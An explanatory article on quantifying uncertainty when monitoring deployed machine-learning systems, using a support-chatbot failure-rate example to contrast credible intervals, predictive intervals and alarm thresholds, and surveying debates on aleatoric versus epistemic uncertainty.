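# Parameter uncertainty and noise in machine-learning monitoring: when to trust a Bayesian credible band

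## What a monitoring band claims

Machine-learning monitoring means watching a system after its release to check that it still works as intended, because conditions in use differ from those in testing and keep changing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works and describes several ways a system's performance can decline: the incoming data drift away from the training data, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes, or a fault enters the surrounding software. Monitoring teams therefore reduce a system's behaviour to a few numbers, such as the daily share of wrong outputs, and plot them over time.

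Those numbers vary from day to day even when the system has not changed. To separate ordinary variation from real trouble, a team can draw a band on the chart and raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. One way to calculate the band is with Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data arrive. The band is harder to interpret than to draw because it can reflect uncertainty about the system's true failure rate, chance variation in daily results, or both. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate but not the chance variation.

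Practitioners say they lack guidance on this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026, draws on three workshops from 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop attendee called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and how statistics must change when a system moves from development to production. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Teams hope a band will give them both a baseline and a threshold. NIST staff reconstructed these remarks from notes and kept the speakers anonymous, so the remarks are evidence of what people in the field find missing but don't measure how many teams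 ignore uncertainty.

### A support chatbot

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot. Each day, reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers and mark each one as acceptable or as a failure, meaning wrong or harmful. The company wants to know the failure rate, which is the long-run share of all the chatbot's answers that are failures, but it sees only the number of failures in each day's sample.

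Having people check answers is expensive, and many teams don't do it. Naveed and colleagues note that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so teams rely on indirect signs such as changes in the input data. The chatbot team does have people checking its answers, and we assume for now that they make no mistakes.

The team learns what normal looks like from a reference period, a stretch of data it believes to be normal. Over ten days, the checkers read 2,000 answers and found 100 failures, or 5%.

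### From prior to posterior

Before looking at these data, the team writes down how plausible it finds each possible failure rate from 0% to 100%. This is the prior. A flat prior, the simplest choice, treats every rate as equally plausible. The team also needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each candidate rate. A hundred failures in 2,000 answers are about 6.5 times as probable if the true rate is 5% as they are if it is 6%, and more than a million times as probable as they are if it is 8%. Bayes' rule combines the two:

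p(rate | data) = p(data | rate) × p(rate) / p(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the failure rate after the team has combined the data with the prior. The term p(data) only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

For pass/fail data, updating the prior only requires counting failures and successes. Beta distributions are a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, each defined by two numbers. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) shows that a Beta prior leads to a Beta posterior, with the failures added to the first number and the successes to the second. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), so the reference period's 100 failures and 1,900 successes give Beta(101, 1901). Its mean is about 5.0%, and its middle 95% runs from about 4.1% to 6.0%. This range is a 95% credible interval because it holds 95% of the posterior.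 The flat prior has little influence here because it counts as only two extra answers, one failure and one success, alongside 2,000 real ones.

A credible band is a series of credible intervals plotted over time. Its width depends on how much data goes into each interval. If the team used only each day's 200 answers, a day with 10 failures would give an interval of about 2.8% to 9.0%, more than three times as wide as the interval from the whole reference period.

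In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this model to pass/fail judgements of language models, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request or an agent completes a task. They run each prompt many times and estimate a separate rate for each, whereas the chatbot team samples different conversations and estimates one rate for all of them. They point out that if the judge behaves randomly, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not just the system. The chatbot team would have the same problem if its checkers were careless.

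### Would more checked answers shrink it?

That question separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Had the reference period lasted 40 days and produced 400 failures in 8,000 answers, the credible interval would have run from about 4.5% to 5.5%, roughly half its actual width. Uncertainty about the failure rate is parameter uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. It concerns a fixed quantity in the model, and relevant data can reduce it.

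Even a team that knew the failure rate was exactly 5% could not predict whether 7 or 13 of tomorrow's 200 checked answers would fail. This variation, which would remain even if the team knew the model's parameters exactly, is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. No amount of past data removes it. Checking 800 answers tomorrow instead of 200 would make the daily share of failures vary less, but that share is a different quantity from the count out of 200.

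Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast by comparing a guess about whether a coin will land heads or tails with a guess about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no comparable way to learn the result of the toss beforehand. In less clear cases, the distinction depends partly on the model, and specialists disagree about where to draw it.

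### Three questions about one chart

The credible interval on the chatbot's chart shows only where the true failure rate probably lies. An operator may also want to know how many of tomorrow's answers will fail, or whether an alarm will point to a real problem, but the interval doesn't show either.

To predict tomorrow's count, the team needs a predictive interval, a range for the next observation that accounts for both parameter uncertainty and noise. The team calculates the probability of each count from 0 to 200 under each possible failure rate, then averages these probabilities over the posterior. In the example, the count has about a 96% probability of falling between 4 and 16. That is 2% to 8% of 200 answers, a range about three times as wide as the credible interval. Almost all of the spread is noise, since the same range would have a probability of about 97% if the team knew the rate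 was exactly 5%.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write that people often confuse uncertainty about a model's parameters with uncertainty about future outcomes. They add that a team can check tomorrow whether the count fell inside the predictive interval, but can never look up the true rate to check the credible interval.

An alarm threshold based on this confusion produces too many false alarms, which are alarms that fire when nothing has changed. Suppose an operator raises an alarm whenever a day's share lies above the interval of 4.1% to 6.0%, which means on any day with 13 or more failures. Even if the true rate stays at exactly 5%, the alarm will fire on about 20% of days. An alarm set at 17 or more failures, just above the predictive interval, would fire by mistake on about 2.4% of days.

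Experiments suggest that readers do mistake uncertainty about an average for the spread of individual results. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) invited online participants to rent a better boulder that would win a sliding contest about 57% of the time. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the average distance, the non-Bayesian counterpart of credible intervals, and others saw ranges for individual slides. Those who saw the confidence intervals offered more money and overestimated the boulder's advantage, and in a second experiment such readers underestimated how much individual slides vary. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, found that medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty made similar overestimates, and that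 readings were more accurate when a chart showed both the uncertainty about the average and the spread of individual outcomes. These studies tested treatment effects, not monitoring dashboards, but an operator who reads a narrow band for the rate as a range for daily results is making the same mistake.

Charts often leave the meaning of an error bar unclear. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of 2012 *Nature Methods* articles in which 49% of error bars showed the precision of an estimate, 42% showed the spread of the data, and 5% had no explanation.

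Neither interval gives the alarm precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real problem. Precision also depends on how often real problems occur and how many of them the alarm catches. A 95% band therefore does not mean that 95% of alarms are genuine. If the chatbot seldom breaks, most alarms may be false even with a low false-alarm rate.

Measuring a false-alarm rate on real data also takes many comparisons. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a study of reusing stored replies to customer-support questions, compared the rate of correct replies in later data with the rate in a training window. Neither of its two detectors raised a false alarm on the brand whose rate had stayed stable. However, one detector made only eight comparisons per brand, each with a nominal 1% chance of a false alarm. Even if the true chance were 5%, the detector would raise no false alarms in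 eight independent comparisons about two times in three.

### When a 95% interval is right 95% of the time

A credible interval is conditional on the model, including the prior. If the flat prior is acceptable and answers fail independently at one constant rate, there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between 4.1% and 6.0%. A different prior gives a different interval from the same data. Suppose the team based its prior on an older chatbot that failed on 20 of 1,000 answers, and gave each of those answers the same weight as an answer from the new chatbot. The posterior mean would drop to 4.0%, and the interval would run from about 3.3% to 4.7%. Given that prior, this is also a correct 95% credible interval, although it excludes the 5% failure rate that the team observed.

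Coverage is how often the intervals that a procedure makes contain the true value over repeated use. Haußmann and colleagues explain that coverage treats the true rate as fixed while the data, and so the interval, vary from one repetition to the next, whereas a credible interval treats the data as fixed and gives the rate a probability distribution. If the new chatbot's true rate were 5% and the team could repeat its ten-day reference period many times, the interval that relies on the older chatbot would contain 5% only about 22% of the time.

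With plenty of data and a correct model, credibility and coverage converge. Sosa and colleagues cite a 1966 result by John Hartigan that the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. This happens because the data outweigh any prior that does not rule out the true value, a result called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Haußmann and colleagues plot an example with a true rate of 35%. After one observation the posterior still resembles the prior, and after 10,000 it matches the curve that a non-Bayesian analysis would use. The chatbot's reference period has enough data for this. The standard confidence interval for 100 failures in 2,000 is about 4.0% to 6.0%, almost the same as the credible interval from the flat prior.

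A 95% credible interval also has 95% coverage, at any sample size, on average over the prior. If one repeatedly draws a failure rate from the prior, simulates answers at that rate and calculates the interval, 95% of the intervals will contain the rate that produced them. This is a weak guarantee for a monitoring team. Under a flat prior, only one simulated chatbot in 50 has a failure rate between 4% and 6%, and half fail more often than they succeed, so the average is a poor guide to coverage at the rates the team will meet.

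At a particular failure rate, coverage can be far from 95%. If a chatbot never fails, every daily sample of 200 contains 0 failures, and a formula from Sosa and colleagues puts the middle 95% of the posterior between about 0.01% and 1.8%. That interval excludes the true rate of zero every day, so its coverage is 0%. The shortest range that holds 95% of the same posterior is also a 95% credible interval, but it runs from 0% to 1.5% and contains the true rate every day.

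This agreement holds only if the likelihood is right. If one faulty help page makes twenty answers fail on the same afternoon, the failures are not independent, and 2,000 answers contain less information than they would if they were. An interval calculated under the assumption of independence is then too narrow, and more data of the same sort will narrow it further without restoring its coverage.

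## Calculating parameter uncertainty and noise

The law of total variance divides the variance of tomorrow's failure count into one part for parameter uncertainty and one for noise. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Let Y be the number of failures among tomorrow's 200 checked answers, and θ the failure rate. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

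where E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "given". The term E[Var(Y | θ)] is the noise. To get it, the team works out how much the count would vary at each possible failure rate, then averages the results over the posterior. The term Var(E[Y | θ]) is the parameter uncertainty. To get it, the team works out the expected count at each possible rate, then measures how much that expected count varies across the posterior. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the same law to neural networks whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values.

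### The chatbot's two parts

If answers fail independently at a known rate θ, the number of failures in 200 answers has mean 200θ and variance 200θ(1 − θ). The reference period of 2,000 answers gave the posterior Beta(101, 1901), whose mean is 0.05045. Its variance is mean × (1 − mean) / 2,003, or 0.0000239. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, uses the same formula to approximate a flat-prior posterior with a normal curve.

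The noise is the average of 200θ(1 − θ) over this posterior. The average of θ² is the squared mean plus the variance, so

noise = 200 × (0.05045 − 0.05045² − 0.0000239) ≈ 9.58

The expected count is 200θ, and multiplying a quantity by 200 multiplies its variance by 200²:

parameter uncertainty = 200² × 0.0000239 ≈ 0.96

The total variance is about 10.53, and noise makes up 91% of it. Variances are in squared units, here squared failures, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest reporting square roots instead, which are easier to read but can't be added to get the total. The noise has a standard deviation of 3.09 failures and the parameter uncertainty 0.98, but the total standard deviation is 3.25, not their sum of 4.07. A team that calculates the two widths separately and adds them will draw a band that is too wide.

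The noise figure is an estimate. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome under the true process, and all other uncertainty as epistemic. For a chatbot whose true rate is 5%, the aleatoric variance is 9.5. The team doesn't know the true rate, so it averages the variance over the rates it considers plausible and gets 9.58.

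### How the balance shifts

If the reference period had lasted one day, with 10 failures in 200 answers, the posterior would be Beta(11, 191). The same steps would give a noise variance of about 10.2 and a parameter variance of about 10.1, so about half the uncertainty about tomorrow's count would come from not knowing the rate.

In this model, the ratio of parameter variance to noise variance is n/(a + b), where n is the number of answers the team will check tomorrow and a and b are the two numbers that define the Beta posterior. With a flat prior, a + b is the number of reference answers plus two. If the team checks 200 answers a day, the ratio is 200/202 after one day and 200/2,002 after ten, whatever the failure rate. To reduce parameter variance to 1% of the total variance, the team would need about 19,800 reference answers, or 99 days of checking.

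Past some point, a longer reference period improves the estimate of the rate without making tomorrow's count much more predictable. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) makes this point about forecasts for individual offenders, where quadrupling a sample roughly halves a confidence interval but barely changes a prediction interval. For the chatbot, a forty-day reference period would halve the credible interval but lower the standard deviation of tomorrow's count only from 3.25 to 3.12.

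The split between parameter uncertainty and noise also depends on what the team is predicting. Parameter uncertainty is 0.05% of the variance for the next single answer, but half of the variance for the total over the next 2,000 answers. Over many answers, chance failures partly cancel out, while an error in the estimated rate affects every day in the same direction. A claim that "most of the uncertainty is noise" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the quantity being predicted.

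### Using the wrong interval

The right limits for an alarm on the daily count come from the predictive interval. For a Beta posterior, averaging the binomial probabilities gives the beta-binomial distribution:

P(Y = y) = C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y answers out of n, and B is the beta function, which standard statistical software provides. With n = 200, a = 101 and b = 1901, the narrowest range that holds at least 95% of the probability is 4 to 16 failures.

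The most common mistake is to use the credible interval for the rate as the alarm threshold. An alarm that fires only above the interval gives false alarms on about 20% of days. If it also fires below the interval, only 9 to 12 failures count as normal, and at a true rate of exactly 5% the count falls outside that range on about 53% of days. Averaged over the posterior, the figure is 55%.

Collecting more data makes this mistake worse. As the reference period grows, the credible interval narrows around 5%, until only a day with exactly 10 failures counts as normal. But 87% of ordinary days have some other number of failures, so a team that lengthened its reference period to reduce false alarms would get more of them.

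The article *Prediction Interval* notes that this error is known as the confidence-level misconception among researchers who repeat experiments. *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) attributes part of the problem to training, which covers inference about populations thoroughly but includes little on prediction outside regression courses.

A subtler version of the error is to use the right kind of range but treat the estimated rate as exact. After a single reference day with 10 failures, a team that took 5% as the true rate would again set limits of 4 and 16, whereas the beta-binomial calculation gives 3 and 20. Averaged over the posterior from that one day, about 14% of ordinary days would fall outside the narrower limits.

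*Bayesian Control Chart for the Fraction of Nonconforming Units* (Raubenheimer and van der Merwe, 2014) uses simulated factory inspections to compare beta-binomial limits with the traditional ones, which sit three standard deviations either side of the average and ignore parameter uncertainty. The target false-alarm rate was 0.27%. With two reference samples of 25 items, the traditional limits gave an average false-alarm rate of 1.8%, and the beta-binomial limits gave between 0.33% and 0.36%, depending on the prior. With ten samples of 20 items, both gave a little under 0.4%.

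Raubenheimer and van der Merwe's two false-alarm rates are not fully comparable. They calculated the Bayesian rate from the predictive distribution that had set the limits, so it was bound to be near the target, but they calculated the traditional rate from the binomial distribution at a true rate of 50%. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that limits which ignore parameter uncertainty fail when reference data are scarce than that the Bayesian limits would achieve their target at any particular true rate.

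### The opposite mistake

An operator can also use the wide interval when the narrow one is needed. Suppose the chatbot's next ten days bring 140 failures in 2,000 answers, or 7%. The predictive interval for a single day runs from 2% to 8%, which includes 7%, so the operator concludes that nothing has changed.

But the 7% is an average over 2,000 answers, so it varies much less than a single day's rate. If the rate had stayed the same, the ten-day total would probably have been between about 75 and 129 failures. Comparing the two periods directly, with a flat prior on each failure rate, gives an increase of about 2 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 0.5 to 3.5. The probability that the rate has risen is above 99%.

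Checking each day separately would not have settled the question quickly either, because at a true failure rate of 7%, about three days in four would still have between 4 and 16 failures.

Real daily counts often vary more than these figures assume, which widens the correct limits.

### Entropy for classifiers

Variance suits counts. For predictions about categories, machine-learning researchers more often use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

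h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. Depeweg and colleagues give an entropy version of the split alongside the variance version:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy, which is the average of the entropies at each parameter setting, measures noise. The mutual information is the total uncertainty minus the expected entropy, and it measures parameter uncertainty.

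Suppose the chatbot team trains two classifiers to estimate the probability that an answer is a failure, and considers them equally credible. For one answer, they give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each classifier is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the noise is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is the remaining 0.53 bits. For another answer, both classifiers give 0.5. The total entropy is again 1 bit, but the expected entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is noise.

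The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a team that keeps only the average can't tell them apart. Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, describe noise and parameter uncertainty as belonging to different levels. A single predicted probability distribution can represent noise, but representing parameter uncertainty takes a distribution over such distributions. In practice, that usually means the predictions of several models.

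Mutual information also equals the amount by which seeing the true label should reduce uncertainty about the parameters, so it can help a team that can check only some answers choose which ones to check. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) starts from this fact. Before anyone checks the answer they gave 0.1 and 0.9, the team trusts the two classifiers equally, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about which to trust. If a checker marks the answer as a failure, the second classifier becomes nine times as credible as the first, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The reduction of 0.53 bits equals the mutual information. Checking the answer that both rated 0.5 would teach the team nothing about the classifiers.

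Houlsby and colleagues therefore recommend labelling the cases whose predictions differ most across plausible parameter settings. Choosing by total uncertainty instead can waste labels on noisy cases. Depeweg and colleagues tested the idea on three small artificial problems, adding labelled data over 150 rounds. Choosing by mutual information gave better predictions than total entropy on two of the problems and about the same on the third, where the two measures ranked the candidates similarly.

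The entropy and variance versions can give different results. If two equally credible models give a yes/no outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, variance attributes 36% of the uncertainty to noise and entropy attributes 47%. When an outcome can take more than two values, the variance version can miss parameter uncertainty entirely. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that the variance split is exact but summarises uncertainty only through means and variances. Suppose two equally credible models predict a quality score from 0 to 10. One predicts exactly 5, and the other predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 5, so the variance version gives zero parameter uncertainty, although the models never predict the same score. The entropy version gives 1 bit of parameter uncertainty (the mutual information) out of a total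 of 1.5 bits.

In both versions, the terms come from the model and are not measured directly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that with little data, the entropy terms can be poor estimates of the uncertainty that more data would resolve. The terms are also difficult to obtain from large neural networks.

### A weld-inspection decision

Parameter uncertainty can change a decision even when a test shows no errors. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an image classifier inspects X-rays of welds. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British regulatory standard for risk. The classifier sorts each X-ray into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets) or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not fill the joint).

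Di Francesco and colleagues tested the classifier on 246 pictures and recorded the results in a confusion matrix, a table whose rows show how often the classifier chose each label for each true class. They gave each row a flat prior from the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories, and updated it by adding the row's counts.

The classifier identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration. With the observed miss rate of zero, automation would cost £3,000 per such weld, the price of the repair, against £3,350 for a human inspector. But the flat prior adds one imaginary picture to each of the four labels, so the posterior mean for the label "no anomaly" is 1/64, or about 1.6%. An unrepaired weld of this kind costs £97,500 on average under the paper's assumptions, so this probability adds about £1,520 and raises the expected cost of automation to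 about £4,500, more than that of the human inspector.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior because no one observed a miss. If the prior had counted as a total of one imaginary picture instead of four, automation would cost about £3,390, almost the same as the inspector. With the flat prior, the classifier would need to classify about 270 welds of this kind without an error, instead of 60, to become cheaper. Di Francesco and colleagues also use illustrative costs and assume that human inspectors never err, which favours the inspectors.

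The choice between inspector and classifier depends only on the average probability of each error. Separating parameter uncertainty from noise matters when deciding whether to pay for more testing, because testing can reduce only parameter uncertainty. For 100 pictures of welds with lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge of the classifier's error rates would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, since no plausible result would change which method is cheapest. They conclude that testing should go where it could change a decision, which is not necessarily where uncertainty is greatest.

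### Matching intervals to questions

The chatbot figures below use the ten-day reference period of 100 failures in 2,000 answers.

| Operator's question | What to calculate | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What is the long-run failure rate? | Credible interval for the rate | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| Is today's count unusual? | Predictive interval for one day's count | 4 to 16 failures in 200 |
| Is the total for the last ten days unusual? | Predictive interval for a ten-day total | About 75 to 129 failures in 2,000 |
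| How much has the rate changed? | Credible interval for the difference between two periods | After 140 failures in 2,000: up by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points |
| Does this alarm point to a real problem? | Alarm precision, which neither interval gives | Depends on how often real problems occur and how many the alarm catches |

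## Deciding what counts as reducible

The variance calculation assumed that every answer has the same chance of failing. Any variation this model doesn't explain ends up in the noise term, so the team largely decided what would count as noise when it chose the model.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, set out this view for engineers who analyse risk and reliability. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on the model and on what the modeller hopes to do with it, so two competent teams could label the same variation differently and both be right.

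### Noise until someone records the product

Suppose the chatbot's company sells an established product and a new one, and the chatbot fails on 2% of questions about the established product and 12% of questions about the new one. The company runs promotions on half of days. The new product accounts for 10% of questions on ordinary days and 50% on promotion days, so the failure rate is 3% on ordinary days and 7% on promotion days. Ten days, five of each kind, would produce about 100 failures in 2,000 answers, the same total as in the reference period.

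If the checkers record only whether each answer failed, the daily count has a variance of about 25.4, compared with 9.5 at a constant failure rate of 5%. The team cannot explain the excess, so it has to treat it as noise. If the checkers also record which product each question was about, the team can estimate how many failures to expect each day, roughly 6 on an ordinary day and 14 on a promotion day. The change in expected failures explains about 16.3 of the 25.4 and leaves 9.1 as noise. The chatbot is the same in both cases, and only the checkers' records differ.

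If the team accepted the variation as noise, the alarm, set at 17 failures, would go off on about a quarter of promotion days although nothing new had gone wrong. The team might also never learn that the chatbot fails six times as often on the new product, which is probably the most useful thing it could find out.

Recording the product also means that each rate is estimated from less data. The single rate was estimated from 2,000 answers and had a credible interval from 4.1% to 6.0%. The new product has only 600 answers, 72 of them failures, and its interval runs from about 10% to 15%. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off for classifiers. A second feature separates the classes better, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also spreads the data over a larger space with more gaps, which raises epistemic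 uncertainty. According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, simpler earthquake hazard models likewise have more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than detailed ones. The chatbot team could go on splitting its data by language, hour and type of customer, but with 200 checked answers a day most groups would soon contain only a handful.

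The label can also change with time. The evening before, the team doesn't know whether tomorrow's customers will ask about the new product, so the mix is noise in its forecast. By the end of the next day, the team has the sample and can allow for the mix. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, apply a similar argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to conversations. If a customer writes "it won't start" without naming the product, the message alone leaves the right answer uncertain, and one could call that uncertainty aleatoric. But a chatbot that can ask "which product?" can reduce it. Once the chatbot stops asking questions, the remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric again, unless it finds another useful question to ask. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) concludes that the dichotomy is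 "not helpful for developing LLM agents", which are systems built on large language models that can act and gather information.

A better model can explain only some of the noise. Haußmann and colleagues contrast a die roll, which someone with enough microscopic detail could predict, with radioactive decay, whose randomness is part of the physical law. Chatbot failures are more like the die roll. A team usually calls them noise because finding each cause would take too much work, and that judgement can change.

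The noise also has to be estimated. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate how random it is from historical records, and the estimate improves with more data. Similarly, ten days of checking would give the chatbot team only a rough idea of how often promotion days occur.

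### A rate of 0 or a rate of 1

People who agree on the model can still disagree about how much parameter uncertainty it contains. Kirchhof and colleagues list nine schools of thought on what epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mean, and show that some of them contradict each other in a very small example.

In a chatbot version of the example, a software update has either left the chatbot with access to its help pages, in which case it never fails, or removed that access, in which case it always fails. The team finds both equally plausible and rules out every failure rate in between. Does the team have a lot of epistemic uncertainty or very little?

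Epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible here if it means disagreement between plausible models. The mutual information from the previous section is 1 bit, because the two candidates make opposite predictions and each is certain. A set of axioms by Wimmer and colleagues instead treats epistemic uncertainty as the number of models that still fit. By that definition it is close to zero, because the team has narrowed a whole range of rates down to two, and the most uncertain team is one with a flat distribution over all rates. A third approach measures how much training data lies near the case in question, so it can't be applied without that information.

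Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) compare the two beliefs in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. Both predict a failure with probability one half, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information is 1 bit for the two-candidate belief and about 0.28 bits for the flat one. They argue that disputes about what counts as reducible are really about the choice of model and of the loss that scores its predictions.

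The two definitions are useful to a monitoring team for different purposes. One checked answer would settle which of the two candidates is right, so the high mutual information correctly reflects how valuable that check is. Starting from a flat belief, the team would still have a wide interval after a whole day's checks. The flat belief therefore leaves more checking to do, but its lower mutual information for the next answer suggests the opposite.

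### Where the error of a too-simple model belongs

If the checkers have recorded the product for months but the team still fits one failure rate to everything, checking more answers will not remove the resulting error. It will only make the estimate of that single rate more precise.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe two ways to classify this error. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of the chosen type would still make with unlimited data, which makes the single-rate model's error aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman object that choosing a stronger type of model can also reduce uncertainty. On their account, the error would be epistemic, and only variation that no model could explain from the recorded information would be aleatoric. Variation between products would therefore be aleatoric until the product is recorded in the log, when it would become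 epistemic.

Alamri and colleagues built an artificial classification problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes. A logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, remained more uncertain than the true process however many examples it had. So did neural networks with one or two hidden units, even with 20,000 examples. Wider networks did not, though with only 200 examples the widest became overconfident. Anyone who tested only whether more data helped would have mistaken the excess uncertainty of the models that were too simple for noise.

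They conclude that the question "is this uncertainty reducible?" is incomplete unless it specifies which resource would reduce the uncertainty. They consider data, computing and a larger class of models.

Whether more data would reduce uncertainty can depend on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. The task is to predict a label in a second region, where a hidden yes/no fact determines the label. The standard measure classifies the full one bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of data from the first region reduces it, while a single label from the second region removes it. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty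 that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

The chatbot team would face this problem if the company started letting the chatbot handle refunds, which were absent from the reference period. Thousands more answers about the two products might provide no information about refunds. Young also shows that if a small share of the data comes from the new region, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. If 1% of questions are about refunds, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them, so the team would do better to sample refund answers deliberately.

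Some errors fit poorly into any of these categories because nobody has thought of the missing factor. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineering analysis gave too little attention to how the booster seals would behave at launch temperatures outside the studied range. Making that analysis more precise would not have helped. Kato, Tax and Loog argue that some error of this general kind is always present, because every model simplifies reality.

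### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue that researchers are using two words for at least four things: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much more data would reduce that uncertainty, how accurate the prediction is, and how much the real outcomes vary. They propose to start from the decision someone has to make, with a loss that measures how bad each action would be for each possible state of the world. The uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

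uncertainty = min over actions a of E[loss(a, z)]

Here z is the unknown quantity, and the average is over the decision-maker's current beliefs about it. If the action is to state a single number and the loss is squared error, this formula gives the variance. If the action is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, it gives the entropy. The choice between variance and entropy therefore depends on how the team wants to score its predictions.

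Suppose the chatbot team believes there is a 10% chance that a fault has doubled the failure rate from 5% to 10%. Calling out an engineer when there is no fault wastes £300, leaving a fault alone costs £2,000, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected loss is 10% × £2,000 = £200 for doing nothing and 90% × £300 = £270 for calling the engineer. Doing nothing is therefore the best action, and the team's uncertainty is the expected loss of that action, £200.

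If the probability of a fault were 50%, the best action would be to call the engineer, with an expected loss of £150. In this sense the team is less uncertain at 50% than at 10%, because the choice is easy. Its uncertainty is highest at about 13%, where the two actions have equal expected losses. Entropy, by contrast, is highest at 50% whatever the costs.

How much of the £200 is reducible depends on what data the team would collect. Suppose it could check another 200 of today's answers, and would call the engineer if 15 or more failed. It would miss a real fault about 9% of the time and call the engineer needlessly about 8% of the time, which would reduce the expected loss to about £40. The extra checking is therefore worth up to £160, or 80p an answer. Rereading 200 answers from the reference period would be worth nothing, because any fault arose after that period. Bickford Smith and colleagues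 make the general point that a split into reducible and irreducible parts is well defined only for a stated loss, a stated way of learning from data and a stated policy for gathering it. They add that the full split, which assumes unlimited data, is usually impossible to calculate, so it is more useful to estimate what a realistic amount of data would achieve.

This approach requires a price for a missed fault, which many teams don't have, and Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the right loss can be hard to specify. The £200 is also only as accurate as the 10% used to calculate it. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that teams need to check it against outside evidence.

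### The case for keeping the two words

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that a single probability hides the difference between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, which is important, especially for safety. In their example, a coin toss and the meaning of a Swahili word can get the same probability, but looking up the answer reduces the uncertainty only for the word.

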